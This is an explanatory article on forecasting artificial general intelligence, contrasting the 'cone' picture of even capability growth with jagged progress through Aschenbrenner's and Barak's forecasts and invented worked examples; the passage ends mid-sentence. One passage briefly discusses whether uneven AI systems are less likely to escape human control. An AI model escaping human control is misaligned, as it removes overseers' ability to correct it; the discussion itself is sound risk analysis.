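# Forecasting artificial general intelligence: the cone picture of progress and its alternatives

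## What the cone picture claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, from writing and mathematics to running a project or learning a new job. Many forecasts by governments, companies and researchers of when AGI will arrive rest on the often unstated assumption that AI ability expands at about the same pace in every kind of task until it covers everything people can do. Drawn over time, this even expansion forms a cone. If ability expands unevenly instead, AI may match people at something important many years before it matches them at everything, and a society that times its preparations to AGI may be late in some fields and early in others.

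### Why the definition moves the date

Forecasters who disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive are often using different definitions of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions in current use. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, which the researchers then checked and revised.) OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Another definition requires the skill of a typical worker in most professions, and a much stricter one requires the skill of the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Some forecasters instead define it by its consequences, such as an economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

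These targets differ in height (typical worker or top expert) and in breadth (most tasks, nearly all, or every one). They also refer to different stages of AI development and use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

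The differences can be very large. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even the meaning of the 2047 date is unclear, because the RAND review describes the milestone in one place as machines that outperform people at every task, and in another as machines that do the work of most professions as well as a typical person.

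Common usage has also narrowed. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a shift from "everything a human can do" to "just about all the cognitive tasks". She points out that this shift alone leaves out much human work.

The breadth of a definition of AGI affects the arrival date only if abilities reach human level at different times. If they all reach it together, definitions that require "most tasks", "nearly all tasks" and "every task" are met in the same year, and half of the argument about definitions becomes irrelevant.

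### From a disc to a cone

In the cone picture, each direction from the centre of a flat disc stands for a kind of task, such as writing software, reading a chart or negotiating with a supplier. Distance from the centre stands for how well an AI system does that kind of task. The scale in each direction is chosen so that human level lies at distance 1 and therefore forms a circle around the centre.

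The circle is round because of the scale used. People have strengths and weaknesses of their own, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures a system against a whole population and counts it as smooth if it has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as that population.

Stacking the system's outlines year by year, with time running upwards, produces a solid shape. If the outline starts at the centre and grows at the same constant rate in every direction, the shape is a cone standing on its tip. If growth speeds up, the sides flare outwards, but every horizontal slice is still a circle. Human level doesn't change, so its outline traces an upright cylinder. The cone crosses the cylinder at the same height all the way round, and that height is the date of AGI.

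An outline that grows unevenly looks like a star whose shape changes over time, because some points lengthen quickly while some notches hardly fill. The points pass through the cylinder before the notches do. Each ability has its own crossing date, when AI reaches human level on it.

Let r(θ, t) be the ability in direction θ at time t, with human level at 1. The crossing date T(θ) is when r(θ, t) first reaches 1. AGI arrives at the largest T(θ) if it is defined as human-level ability at every task, and near the middle of the range if it is defined as human-level ability at most tasks. The first serious disruption can come at the smallest T(θ). In a cone, the largest and smallest T(θ) are equal.

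The strict version of the cone picture assumes that all abilities start at the same level and grow at the same pace, because an equal pace does not by itself produce a cone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is at 0.8 of human level in coding, 0.5 in planning and 0.2 in learning on the job, and that it gains 0.1 a year in each. It reaches human level in coding after two years, in planning after five and in learning on the job after eight. Its average reaches human level after five years, three years before all three abilities do.

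A weaker version allows for gaps but expects them to shrink. If the same system gained 0.16 a year in learning on the job, it would catch up with people there after five years, as it would in planning. The weaker version gives nearly the same forecast as the strict one if the gaps close before the average reaches the circle. If they close later, a forecast based on the average will be too early.

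Morris and colleagues propose a measurement to distinguish the versions. They score a system on each task by how many standard deviations it is above or below the human average, and use the spread of those scores as a "jaggedness index". An index of zero means that the system has the same score on every task, as the strict version requires. An index that falls from one generation of models to the next fits the weaker version.

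Few people hold the strict version, and the evidence is against it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review from July, concludes that AI has passed expert baselines on a broad range of bounded tasks with checkable results. It also lists areas where people still have a measurable advantage: reliability over long tasks, genuine novelty, efficient learning, physical skill, and calibration, which means being as confident as one's accuracy warrants. The weaker version is far more common. Toner reports that many of the people she talks to expect unevenness to fade, for instance because AI that can do AI research would fix its own weaknesses, though she argues that it may well last. Morris and colleagues also expect it to persist, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the skills it lacks.

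"Cone picture" is a label for this assumption and belongs to no particular author. It is unrelated to the "cone of uncertainty", the widening band that weather services draw around a hurricane's forecast track. The width of the AGI cone represents ability, while the width of the hurricane cone represents the forecaster's possible error, which grows with distance into the future. A forecaster can be certain that all abilities advance together but have little idea how fast, or can predict separate dates for ten abilities with narrow error bars. *Rethinking AGI* (Henry, 2024) also applies the term "cognitive cone" to AI, in a different sense derived from the biologist Michael Levin's term for the reach, in space and time, of the events that an agent can measure, model and try to affect.

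### Four claims

Anyone who relies on the strict cone accepts four claims:

1. One number describes a system's ability across tasks. In the drawing, that number is the radius of the circle.
2. Abilities reach human level at about the same date.
3. Results on tested tasks predict results on untested ones.
4. No field changes radically, or comes into serious danger, long before the rest.

The strict cone implies all four, but evidence for one need not support the others. In the invented system, coding ability in a given year exactly determines planning ability, so a single number is enough to describe both. The two abilities still reach human level six years apart. A good general score can therefore rank systems correctly, and even predict their results on new tests, without showing whether their abilities reach human level together.

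Forecasters and people who use AI at work both have reason to predict how a system will do on untested tasks from its results on tested ones. Morris and colleagues write that capabilities would be fairly easy to extrapolate if the frontier were smooth, but that with a jagged frontier, an observer who follows only the general level may miss a sudden spike, a kind of task on which a system performs far above that level. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) studies the user's side of the problem with a simple economic model. A system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because the user cannot tell which tasks it will get wrong. Adoption therefore depends on both average quality and how easily users can find the tasks the system does reliably.

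The claim that no field runs far ahead bears most directly on readiness, meaning how well safeguards, institutions and workplaces are prepared for a capability when it arrives. If progress were shaped like the cone, biosecurity officials, network defenders and employment ministries could all prepare for the same date. The change might be abrupt, because Morris and colleagues suggest that smooth systems could have little effect on jobs until they become better value than human labour, after which employers might replace workers quickly and across occupations. They also suggest that more jagged systems would tend to complement workers, who would keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. The paper has no labour-market data to test either part of this hypothesis.

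If progress is uneven, as in the star picture, different capabilities arrive at different times. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion may precede AGI under any definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety frameworks that tie extra safeguards to specific capabilities like these, which would make little sense if a single general level were enough to judge risk. Unevenness can also lower some risks. A system with deep weaknesses may be unable to carry out a long plan across several domains without human help, and Morris and colleagues argue that this would make it less likely to escape human control than a system with more even abilities. But if the uneven system combined great skill in a narrow domain with poor judgement about consequences, it might cause accidents that the more even one would avoid.

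### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

Researchers noticed the unevenness of machine ability long before today's AI. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined seeing and moving over a very long time, so they feel effortless to people, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

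Moravec's gap is roughly between mental and physical tasks. A definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks removes the physical part of the disc and leaves a rounder outline. That outline was still not close to a circle, and the best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment with management consultants.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They registered their analysis plan in advance. On 18 realistic consulting tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent better than that of consultants without it. The researchers also chose one task that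 they judged to be beyond the model's ability, although it looked about as hard as the others. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

The researchers called the irregular boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier", and the term is still used. Because they deliberately chose the only failing task, the result shows that the boundary had at least one deep notch within ordinary office work, but not how many it had. *Organization Science* published the study only in March 2026, as Harvard D3's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) recounts. The figures come from the September 2023 working paper and describe a model released in March 2023, so they don't show where the notch lies for current systems.

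*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later experiment, found a different notch. It tested consultants, data analysts and managers with several generations of models, and showed that analytical work was quickly becoming easier to automate, while tasks that require the worker to carry out a procedure remained much harder. The quality of the models' own output rose with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of people's work with the models stayed flat across generations. This suggests that better models do not automatically produce better results at work, even within a single kind of task.

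### Is there a threshold to forecast?

Some researchers argue that "When will AGI arrive?" is the wrong question if the outline is a star. Sarma and colleagues object that a system might write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning. There is then no single dimension to track, and nobody agrees on how to add the separate abilities together. A forecast of when the total will reach "human level" would depend on the weights the forecaster chose.

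Their reply begins with the strictest definition of AGI, which is performing every task at the level of a human expert. Under that definition, AGI remains a coherent event however uneven the progress, since it happens when a system reaches expert level on the last remaining task. Morris and colleagues preserve the concept in a similar way. They treat a system's level of AGI as the level it reaches on its weakest relevant abilities, even if its other abilities are stronger.

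This saves the definition but weakens the forecast somewhat. Sarma and colleagues concede that a system ahead of people in 80 per cent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 per cent contains. The date depends on the abilities that improve most slowly, and we can infer little about those from rapid progress in others. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters state exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities separately instead of one threshold. A forecaster who follows that advice has to choose the abilities, defend the choice, and predict when AI will cross the threshold for each, including those on which it has made the least progress so far.

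## Aschenbrenner's line from preschooler to AI researcher

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is the clearest published forecast to take the opposite approach, placing all of a system's abilities on one scale and drawing a single line through them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the 165-page essay in June 2024 and argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Its best-known chart plots the growth of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Beside the line, he labels three OpenAI language models by stage of schooling, with GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student. The line continues to an automated AI researcher or engineer around 2027. Toner, who dislikes the chart's vertical axis, calls the chart the epitome of the view that the unevenness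 in AI's abilities will fade.

Aschenbrenner uses two definitions of AGI. One is a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The other is much broader and covers basically every job a person could do remotely. He connects them by arguing that automated researchers would quickly remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. In his forecast, AI research is therefore automated first, but his chart shows progress as a single line.

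### Counting in powers of ten

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase is one order of magnitude, and a threefold increase is about half of one. If C is the computation used to train a model and A is the factor by which better algorithms stretch it, effective compute is E = C × A, and so

log₁₀ E = log₁₀ C + log₁₀ A.

A forecaster can then estimate the two trends separately and add them up.

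For training compute, Aschenbrenner uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. By these estimates, training took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetical operations for GPT-2 (2019), about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020) and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023). Over a decade and a half, training compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year. He thought two more orders of magnitude very likely by the end of 2027 and three plausible, although the third would require a computing cluster costing over $100 billion.

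The best data on algorithmic progress come from ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to reach a given ImageNet score fell by about half an order of magnitude a year. Epoch found a similar rate for language models, but with wider error bars, partly because the leading companies had stopped publishing their efficiency gains.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Basis |
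|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2–3 | Public estimates, then trend and spending plans |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 | Published research, then trend |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 | Sum of the two rows above |
| "Unhobbling" | Raw model to chatbot | Chatbot to remote worker | Separate examples with no common unit |
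| Ability | Preschooler to smart high-school student | High-school student to AI researcher | Analogy |

The best guess of five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, is only slightly higher than the yearly rates imply. Half an order a year from each source gives four orders in four years, and the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is nearly five years.

"Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. These changes include training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, access to tools, and software that helps a model plan and check its work. Human raters liked a small model trained on feedback as much as a model over 100 times larger that lacked this training. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-4 scored 5 per cent in its raw form, 20 per cent as released, and nearly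 40 per cent with better training and tools.

He admits that gains like these are hard to convert into effective compute, and the chart leaves them out, but the forecast depends on them. More effective compute alone would produce a smarter chatbot, whereas he expected a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that a company could take on like a new employee and leave alone with a project for weeks. He thought the model would need a way to learn about the company, the ability to use a computer as a person does, and much longer thinking.

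Aschenbrenner estimates how much models could gain from thinking for longer. At 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, the hundreds of tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amount to a few minutes of human thought, while millions would amount to months. His evidence for the value of this extra thinking comes from one board game, Hex, in which a researcher had found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more computation spent on thinking would equal about three more in training.

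### From computation to school years

The estimates of computation are fairly solid and those of algorithmic progress are rougher, but researchers can measure both quantities. The step from effective compute to a stage of schooling is an analogy.

The line has some support, because test scores do tend to rise with effective compute. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best models' scores rose from about 5 per cent in 2021 to over 90 per cent in 2024, and GPT-4 beat most high-school students on college entrance exams. But Aschenbrenner chose the labels by asking whose performance would have been equally impressive. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could write a few connected sentences, which would be impressive for a preschooler. He calls the comparison "difficult and flawed" but still bases the forecast on it. A critique on the national security site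 Lawfare treats the high-school label for GPT-4 as the essay's first leap of faith, since it is the baseline for the rest.

He also says that AI was advancing at about three times the pace of child development. By his comparison, models covered roughly twelve years of childhood in the four years from 2019 to 2023. Another four years at that pace would turn a 17-year-old into a 29-year-old, about the age at which many people finish a doctorate.

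School years are a useful measure of a child's abilities because those abilities develop together. The same growing brain supports all of them, and ordinary life exercises most of them every day. If a 17-year-old does well in mathematics exams, we can safely assume without testing that she remembers last week's lesson, can use a computer and can spend several days on a project.

GPT-4 could pass many of the same exams without any of them. Aschenbrenner himself lists among its weaknesses a lack of long-term memory, very limited use of computers and an inability to work independently on a problem for a week. Its training helps explain the difference. The internet is full of questions and answers but, as he notes, has very little text that records someone's complete reasoning over a month of work. A model acquires the abilities that its data and training reward, not necessarily in the order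 children acquire them.

Aschenbrenner knew that GPT-4 was uneven, but he argued that the "raw intelligence" was mostly there and that most of the gaps came from fixable limitations. This is the weaker version of the cone picture, in which gaps exist but soon close. It may be right about any particular gap, but counting orders of magnitude can't show how long that gap will take to close.

Outside the chart, Aschenbrenner does consider the order in which abilities arrive. AI research happens on computers, while much biological research needs laboratories, so he suggests that AI might automate its own development before it makes extreme biological weapons possible. Governments waiting for biological risks as a warning sign might then get no warning before AI progress accelerated sharply. This argument about readiness depends on AI progressing unevenly across abilities.

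Before Aschenbrenner, Ajeya Cotra had also used computation to forecast a date by comparing machines with living things. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. Her "anchors" included the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the far larger amount evolution needed to produce a brain. She was very uncertain about the threshold and spread her probability over many orders of magnitude, but the forecast still depended on a single quantity, the date when someone could afford enough training. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that automating most of AI research might be enough, whereas she had originally imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does.

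### The defence of a crude line

A forecaster can accept that the labels are arbitrary and still trust the line more than a detailed forecast. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker draws on his experience at METR to defend extrapolation. He writes that most people who follow AI begin by distrusting it, make their own implicit guesses about progress, and then notice that the straight line did better. A detailed forecast requires a judgement about every obstacle, and forecasters have often assumed that problems that looked hard would last.

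In August 2021, for example, professional forecasters predicted the best score on the MATH benchmark for June 2022, and the actual result of about 50 per cent was far above the top of their range. More recently, a writer who takes fast progress seriously also underestimated it. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, reports that in August 2025 its author expected a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. By September 2026, the best models had already saturated it, scoring too high for the benchmark to separate them.

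Both examples come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Becker's claim is broader. He accepts that AI is far better at some things than others, but assumes as a starting point that its abilities, including writing quality and research judgement, improve at similar rates. He says he doesn't believe this literally. He cites two METR colleagues' comparison of AI progress in different kinds of work, but more as an illustration than as evidence.

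Even if Becker is right, abilities that improve at similar rates from different starting levels will cross a given level at different dates, as they did for the invented system with unequal skills in coding, planning and learning on the job. His argument therefore supports drawing a line for each ability much more than it supports using one set of labels for all of them.

He also distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from later training. Pre-training tends to raise ability across the board. Later training improves performance on chosen kinds of problem, because companies can't afford to build training exercises for everything and the gains carry over imperfectly to other work. Aschenbrenner's scale suits pre-training better, but since 2024 much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens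 whatever worked. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, while the growth of pre-training has slowed somewhat. So one more order of magnitude may improve a model's coding a great deal and its ability to run a project much less.

One part of Aschenbrenner's case doesn't depend on the labels. He argues that forecasters should first estimate how many orders of magnitude AGI requires, with uncertainty, and then convert that estimate into years. Companies were adding about five orders of magnitude in four years, but couldn't continue for long because spending on one cluster would approach a trillion dollars and the easy gains from specialised chips would run out. If the requirement could lie anywhere in a wide range, AGI is most likely to arrive in the years when companies move through that range fastest. That would make this decade the most likely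 time for AGI, and if it didn't arrive by then, it could be a long way off. 80,000 Hours makes much the same argument and expects shortages of chips and other inputs from around 2030.

### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner has been about right on computation. Delisle's (2025) one-year retrospective on *Situational Awareness* compared Aschenbrenner's estimates with public data up to June 2025 and found that they mostly held, but warned that the figures for algorithms and unhobbling were especially noisy. 80,000 Hours now estimates that training compute grows over fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, or twelvefold together, compared with the tenfold implied by Aschenbrenner's two trends. At the current pace, a company could train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by around 2028, which is close to his schedule.

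AI revenue also reached around the level Aschenbrenner suggested, though slightly late. He suggested, "very naively" by his own account, that one big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of all frontier AI at around that level in autumn 2026. Dubach's May 2026 scorecard, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, also credits him with seeing early that electricity would limit growth more than chips would.

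Aschenbrenner's predictions about exams were largely right. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60 per cent on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and he expected models to master the benchmark within a generation or two. Dubach reports a score of 94.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Aschenbrenner also predicted that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* judges this clearly true for homework and exams but ambiguous otherwise. Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), goes further and counts the prediction that AI would outperform people with doctorates "at intellectual tasks" as fulfilled. That claim is too broad, because it fits many scientific questions and some mathematical research but not intellectual work in general.

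Coding is also close to the line. By early 2026, many software engineers had found AI agents, which carry out long chains of steps towards a goal, reliable enough to be extremely useful. 80,000 Hours reports that the best models succeed half the time on METR's software, AI research and cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person over 16 hours. For an 80 per cent success rate, the task length drops to about three hours. An employer who wants to leave a worker alone for weeks needs a success rate much closer to 80 per cent than 50, on far longer tasks.

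The drop-in remote worker has not arrived, and the three things it needed have advanced at different speeds. Longer thinking came first, with OpenAI's o1, released only months after the essay. It could reason for the equivalent of about an hour, compared with about a minute for its predecessor. Computer use has improved more slowly, although Anthropic's Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours from the screen image alone, which is around human level. Learning about the job remains the largest gap. Aschenbrenner hoped that a model could learn this by reading a company's documents and messages, but 80,000 Hours still lists learning from small amounts of data, and continuing to learn after training, among AI's biggest weaknesses. It says these weaknesses help explain why AI performs poorly on long projects that depend on a lot of background knowledge, and it concludes that AI still can't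 do most jobs.

The same article extrapolates current trends to a general digital worker by the early 2030s, several years after Aschenbrenner's date, even though its author shares his method and much of his outlook. Aschenbrenner's schedule has therefore held up best where progress is easiest to check and worst for the broad range of office work that "remote worker" covers.

He also expected an abrupt jump in economic value once companies could install drop-in workers, because less complete systems would take so much effort to fit into existing workplaces. Growth was steadier than that, and uneven systems earned a great deal of money before any such worker existed. By 80,000 Hours' figures, frontier AI revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in 2026.

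Aschenbrenner's deadline for an automated AI researcher, the end of 2027, has not yet passed. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* reports that in a November 2026 letter to investors, he predicted that Claude would automate 95 per cent of Anthropic's research by November 2027. Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* gives his expected date for AGI as around 2027–2028, barely later than his 2024 forecast. As Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, he now runs an investment fund that bets on this view, so he is not a neutral judge of it. If he is right about the research, the timing of everything else will depend on how quickly automated researchers can develop missing abilities such as learning on the job.

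## Barak's separate curves and the dates that follow from them

The computer scientist Boaz Barak published *The shape of AGI* in 2023, a year before Aschenbrenner's essay, as a blog post deliberately limited to "cartoons" and rough arithmetic. He started from the same growth in computation as Aschenbrenner but predicted that AI would eventually reach AGI with a mix of skills unlike any person's. He expected AI and people to remain "incomparable" for a long time afterwards, perhaps longer than it takes to reach AGI.

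Barak used "AGI" to mean a system that does most of the tasks in most remote jobs better than the median worker. A system could meet this definition and still fail at many tasks and at some whole jobs. He also expected AGI to arrive gradually.

### A steady average made of steep curves

Barak assumes that ability grows with the logarithm of computation. He gives this only as a drawing, but it is easy to write down. If C is the computation behind a model and A is its ability on some broad measure, then

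A = a + b log₁₀ C,

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount, b, to ability. The computation that a given sum of money buys grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows by a constant amount each year and ability rises along a straight line.

This is one reason why Barak did not expect AI to race past people in office work as it had in chess and Go. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the computation adds only 0.3b, so if one model works at a novice's level, a model two or four times as large, affordable a few years later, need not beat everyone. As evidence, he compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which by outside estimates took about 100 times as much computation to train. On exams, benchmarks and small systems of equations, he judged GPT-4 better in the way that a college student is better than a high-school student. Both models are now outdated, and the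 comparison supports the logarithm only loosely because it relies on the same kind of schooling analogy as Aschenbrenner's.

Barak greatly underestimated the pace of progress. He assumed that effective compute for a fixed, very large investment would grow tenfold every five to ten years, even with better algorithms. 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms alone now produce a tenfold gain in about two years. If the whole trend runs faster, the time until each ability reaches human level shrinks by the same factor, but the order stays the same.

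Individual skills often don't follow the straight line. On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until their computation passes a threshold, and then their scores climb within an order of magnitude or two. Barak draws each skill as an S-curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. When he averages five such curves with randomly placed steep parts, the average rises slowly and fairly evenly. He argues that a job behaves like this average because it consists of many tasks.

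Suppose, for illustration, that each of five skills takes two orders of magnitude of computation to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, and that each curve's midpoint comes two orders of magnitude after the previous one's. The average then takes about eight orders of magnitude to make the same climb. Someone who tracks only the average sees steady progress and misses the abrupt rise in each skill.

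But averaging suits only jobs in which partial ability has partial value. If a job needs all five skills at once, its output follows the weakest one, which stays below 10 per cent for most of that period and then rises sharply at the end. Long tasks can behave similarly, with small, steady improvements in each step producing a large jump in useful work. A system that gets each step of a 100-step task right 98 per cent of the time completes the whole task about 13 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent a step, it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time.

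Something like this may have happened to coding agents at the end of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin recounts that programmers suddenly found they could leave agents alone with substantial projects. He saw no progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning. The best explanation he had found was that more data and computation had made errors at each step rare enough that delegating work saved time.

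A reviewer of *The shape of AGI* on the forum LessWrong later asked whether AI was getting steadily better at all tasks or suddenly better at one after another. The largest test of this so far is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They had experienced workers evaluate models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's database of occupations, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which ability jumps abruptly on a narrow set of tasks. Progress mostly resembled a "rising tide". On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in spring 2024 and over 70 per cent by autumn 2025.

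This result fits Barak's smooth average, since a work task usually draws on several skills, but it is evidence against steep jumps in whole tasks. It also gives some support to the cone picture within office work. The study covers only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it leaves out laboratory work and other areas where progress might be slowest. Mertens and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, models will succeed on most text tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. Success means work of minimally sufficient quality, a lower standard than Barak's above-median worker.

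### A mixture of skills

Barak also argues that a single number cannot measure general intelligence, as it can strength at chess. A system that performs at half of human level probably does some things better than people and others far worse. In his examples from 2023, GPT-4 scored above the median in 20 of the college-level exams that American high-school students take, but it lost at noughts and crosses when told to play perfectly, and failed to identify the loss. Anthropic's Claude 2 also lost, and declared a draw. Hardly anyone with those exam results would be so weak at noughts and crosses.

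Barak expected developers to fix some of these oddities, but he thought the underlying difference would last, because a language model learns from far more text than anyone could read and is trained to capture what humanity knows rather than how one person thinks. Wiblin reports a newer rule of thumb from METR that describes a similar mixture of abilities. When a model succeeds half the time on a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A model described as "50 per cent reliable" would therefore be fully dependable on some tasks and useless on others.

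For this reason Barak expected firms to reorganise their work around what AI does well. He did not expect AI systems to become the drop-in replacements for workers that Aschenbrenner would predict a year later. Translation was his main example, because it uses text, has plenty of training data and has had usable software since 2006. Yet human translators were still working in 2023, often correcting a machine's first draft. He also cited the finding that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. Self-driving cars had shown how long it can take to get from handling 99 per cent of situations to driving without supervision.

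These examples concern adoption as well as ability. Even if AI could do all the work of a lawyer or politician, the job might stay with people because, as Barak suggests, clients and voters want someone who shares their values. The examples are therefore better evidence about when jobs will change than about when AI will reach human level.

A reader of the essay objected that Barak had treated skills as too independent of one another. As models grew, they learned to reason step by step, use tools and check their own work, and each of these abilities improved their results in many fields. In 2021, researchers estimated that a score of 40 per cent on the MATH benchmark would require a model with 10³⁵ parameters unless algorithms improved. Two years later, GPT-4 scored 73 per cent using a program that ran code. Barak replied that such discoveries make the line steeper without changing its shape,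 and that progress would stay on trend only if they kept coming.

Barak's reply addresses the average, but the objection matters more for the gaps between crossing dates. A skill that improves many others moves their curves forward together and brings their crossing dates closer to one another. The size of this effect determines how far actual progress departs from the cone.

Three years after the essay, the mixture persists. Wiblin describes systems that can complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, but still struggle to run a business. Experimenters have tested them in simulations of a vending-machine company and put them in charge of a real café and a shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He attributes the lead in software mainly to feedback. A computer can check whether code works, so companies can train models on a verifiable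 reward, which needs no human judge. Companies also concentrated on coding because it sells well and helps with their own research.

That explanation differs from Barak's. If the profile reflects what companies can check and choose to train, it could change when they find a way to check something else. Barak's main prediction is also still untested, because it concerns the period after AGI. By his definition, that period doesn't seem to have begun, since 80,000 Hours still finds that AI can't do most jobs. An uneven profile in 2026 fits equally well with the view that the gaps will close shortly before AGI.

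### Five skills and their dates

If each skill improves along its own curve, each has its own date for reaching human level. In the following invented example, human level is 100 for every skill and each skill improves along a straight line. The number of years to human level is 100 minus today's level, divided by the yearly gain.

| Skill | Level today | Gain per year | Years until human level |
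|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Writing | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Computer use | 60 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Long-term memory | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Physical laboratory skill | 30 | 5 | 14 |

The average level today is 56 and rises by 12.2 a year, so it reaches 100 in about 3.6 years ((100 − 56) / 12.2). Five forecasters could agree on every number in the table and still give five different dates for AGI.

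| What "AGI" requires | Years until it arrives |
|---|---|
| Human level in the first skill | 0.5 |
| Human level in a majority of the skills | 2.5 |
| Human level on average | 3.6 |
| Human level in all four cognitive skills | 8 |
| Human level in all five skills | 14 |

After 3.6 years the system has the mixture of abilities Barak describes. It scores about 162 in coding, 118 in computer use and 116 in writing, but only 56 in long-term memory and 48 in laboratory work. The surplus in coding makes up for the shortfall in memory when the scores are averaged, but it would be of little help to an employer whose assistant forgets last week's decisions.

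Faster progress in the leading skill can shorten a forecast based on the average without bringing a broadly capable system any closer. If coding improved by 40 points a year, twice as fast as in the table, the average would reach human level after 2.7 years, almost a year sooner. The date for all cognitive skills would stay at eight years, unless better coding also sped up the other skills. If long-term memory improved twice as fast instead, the average would reach human level only about six months sooner, but all cognitive skills would reach it in four years rather than eight.

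The straight lines make the example more certain than real forecasts are. If long-term memory follows one of Barak's S-curves and is still on the flat part, its present rate of progress is little help in predicting when that progress will speed up. It might reach human level in three years or in 30.

A government that timed all its preparations to the average date would be about three years late for coding and ten years early for laboratory work.

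### The questions behind 2047 and 2116

Published forecasts rarely include such a table. Most surveys contain one or two questions about AGI, and respondents decide for themselves which skill will delay it.

The best-known dates come from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when AI would outperform people at everything, wording the question in terms of either tasks or occupations. The task version, which 1,714 people answered, defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation version, which 774 people answered, defined full automation of labour as the point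 when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

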